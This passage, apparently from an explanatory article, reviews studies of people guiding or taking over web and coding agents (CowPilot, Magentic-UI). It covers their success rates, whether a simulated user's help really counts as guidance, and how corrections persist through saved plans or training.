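| Person with Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.2 |

With GPT-4o, the person did about a ninth of the work they did alone, and the person and agent together completed almost twice as many tasks as the agent alone. The pair's lead over the person alone is much less certain because it amounts to fewer than two tasks out of 27. With the weaker model, the pair did slightly worse than the person alone. The users knew the system far better than ordinary people would.

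A person and an agent working together can outperform the agent alone more easily than they can outperform the person alone. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions. A task like finding a forum post may suit a pair better, because it's usually obvious when the agent is stuck.

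The main quantitative test of guidance used simulated users. Mozannar and colleagues gave Magentic-UI 162 questions that required web searches, files or code. The agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. A second language model then played the user, commenting on the plan and answering requests for help. The success rate rose to 51.9% when this simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question, and to 42.6% when it had no such plan but ran on a stronger model.

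When the simulated user had the solution plan, Magentic-UI asked for help on only 10% of the questions, and about once each time. But some of the improvement may not have come from guidance. The simulated user supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one, which happened on 18% of the questions. It also leaked the correct answer in about 6% of the cases where the agent did answer.

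*CowPilot* tested takeover by expert users and found a gain of 47 percentage points, while Magentic-UI tested guidance by a language model on a different set of tasks and found a gain of 22. Because the tasks and the source of help differed, these gains don't show that takeover works better than guidance. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to give people the same agent and tasks, let some only send messages and others only take over, and measure both success and effort. *AgentGUI* (2026), which introduces a tool for supervising several agents at once, lists experiments with live human steering as future work.

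### How long a correction lasts

A message normally affects an agent only while the message remains in its context. The model doesn't change, so an agent corrected about a shuttle stop today may start with the wrong one again tomorrow. In Tang and colleagues' data, coding sessions had a problem 52% of the time when the previous session had one, and 34% of the time otherwise. Lost corrections could explain part of this difference, but so could some projects being harder than others.

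A system can also save a correction as text without training the model. After a task, Magentic-UI can turn the whole session, including the user's messages, into a plan for next time. The user can read and edit this plan, which matters if the correction was a one-off. If the employee needed the north gate only because of a dentist's appointment, she can change the stop back before she saves the plan.

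Training, by contrast, changes the model's behaviour in later sessions, possibly for other users too. *CowPilot* records people's actions partly so that researchers can train agents on them. Guo and colleagues did train models on recorded interventions, but only to predict when people would step in. The agent that did the tasks stayed the same, so the system got better at choosing when to ask the user but no better at tasks such as booking a flight. Some Claude Code users let Anthropic use their sessions for training, so their corrections could affect later models.

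A designer who trains a software agent on users' corrections has to decide which ones it should learn from, as with robots. Learning "Check that the seat is still free before paying" would help almost everyone, but an agent that learned one user's "Pick me up at the north gate" as a general rule would send everyone else to the wrong stop.
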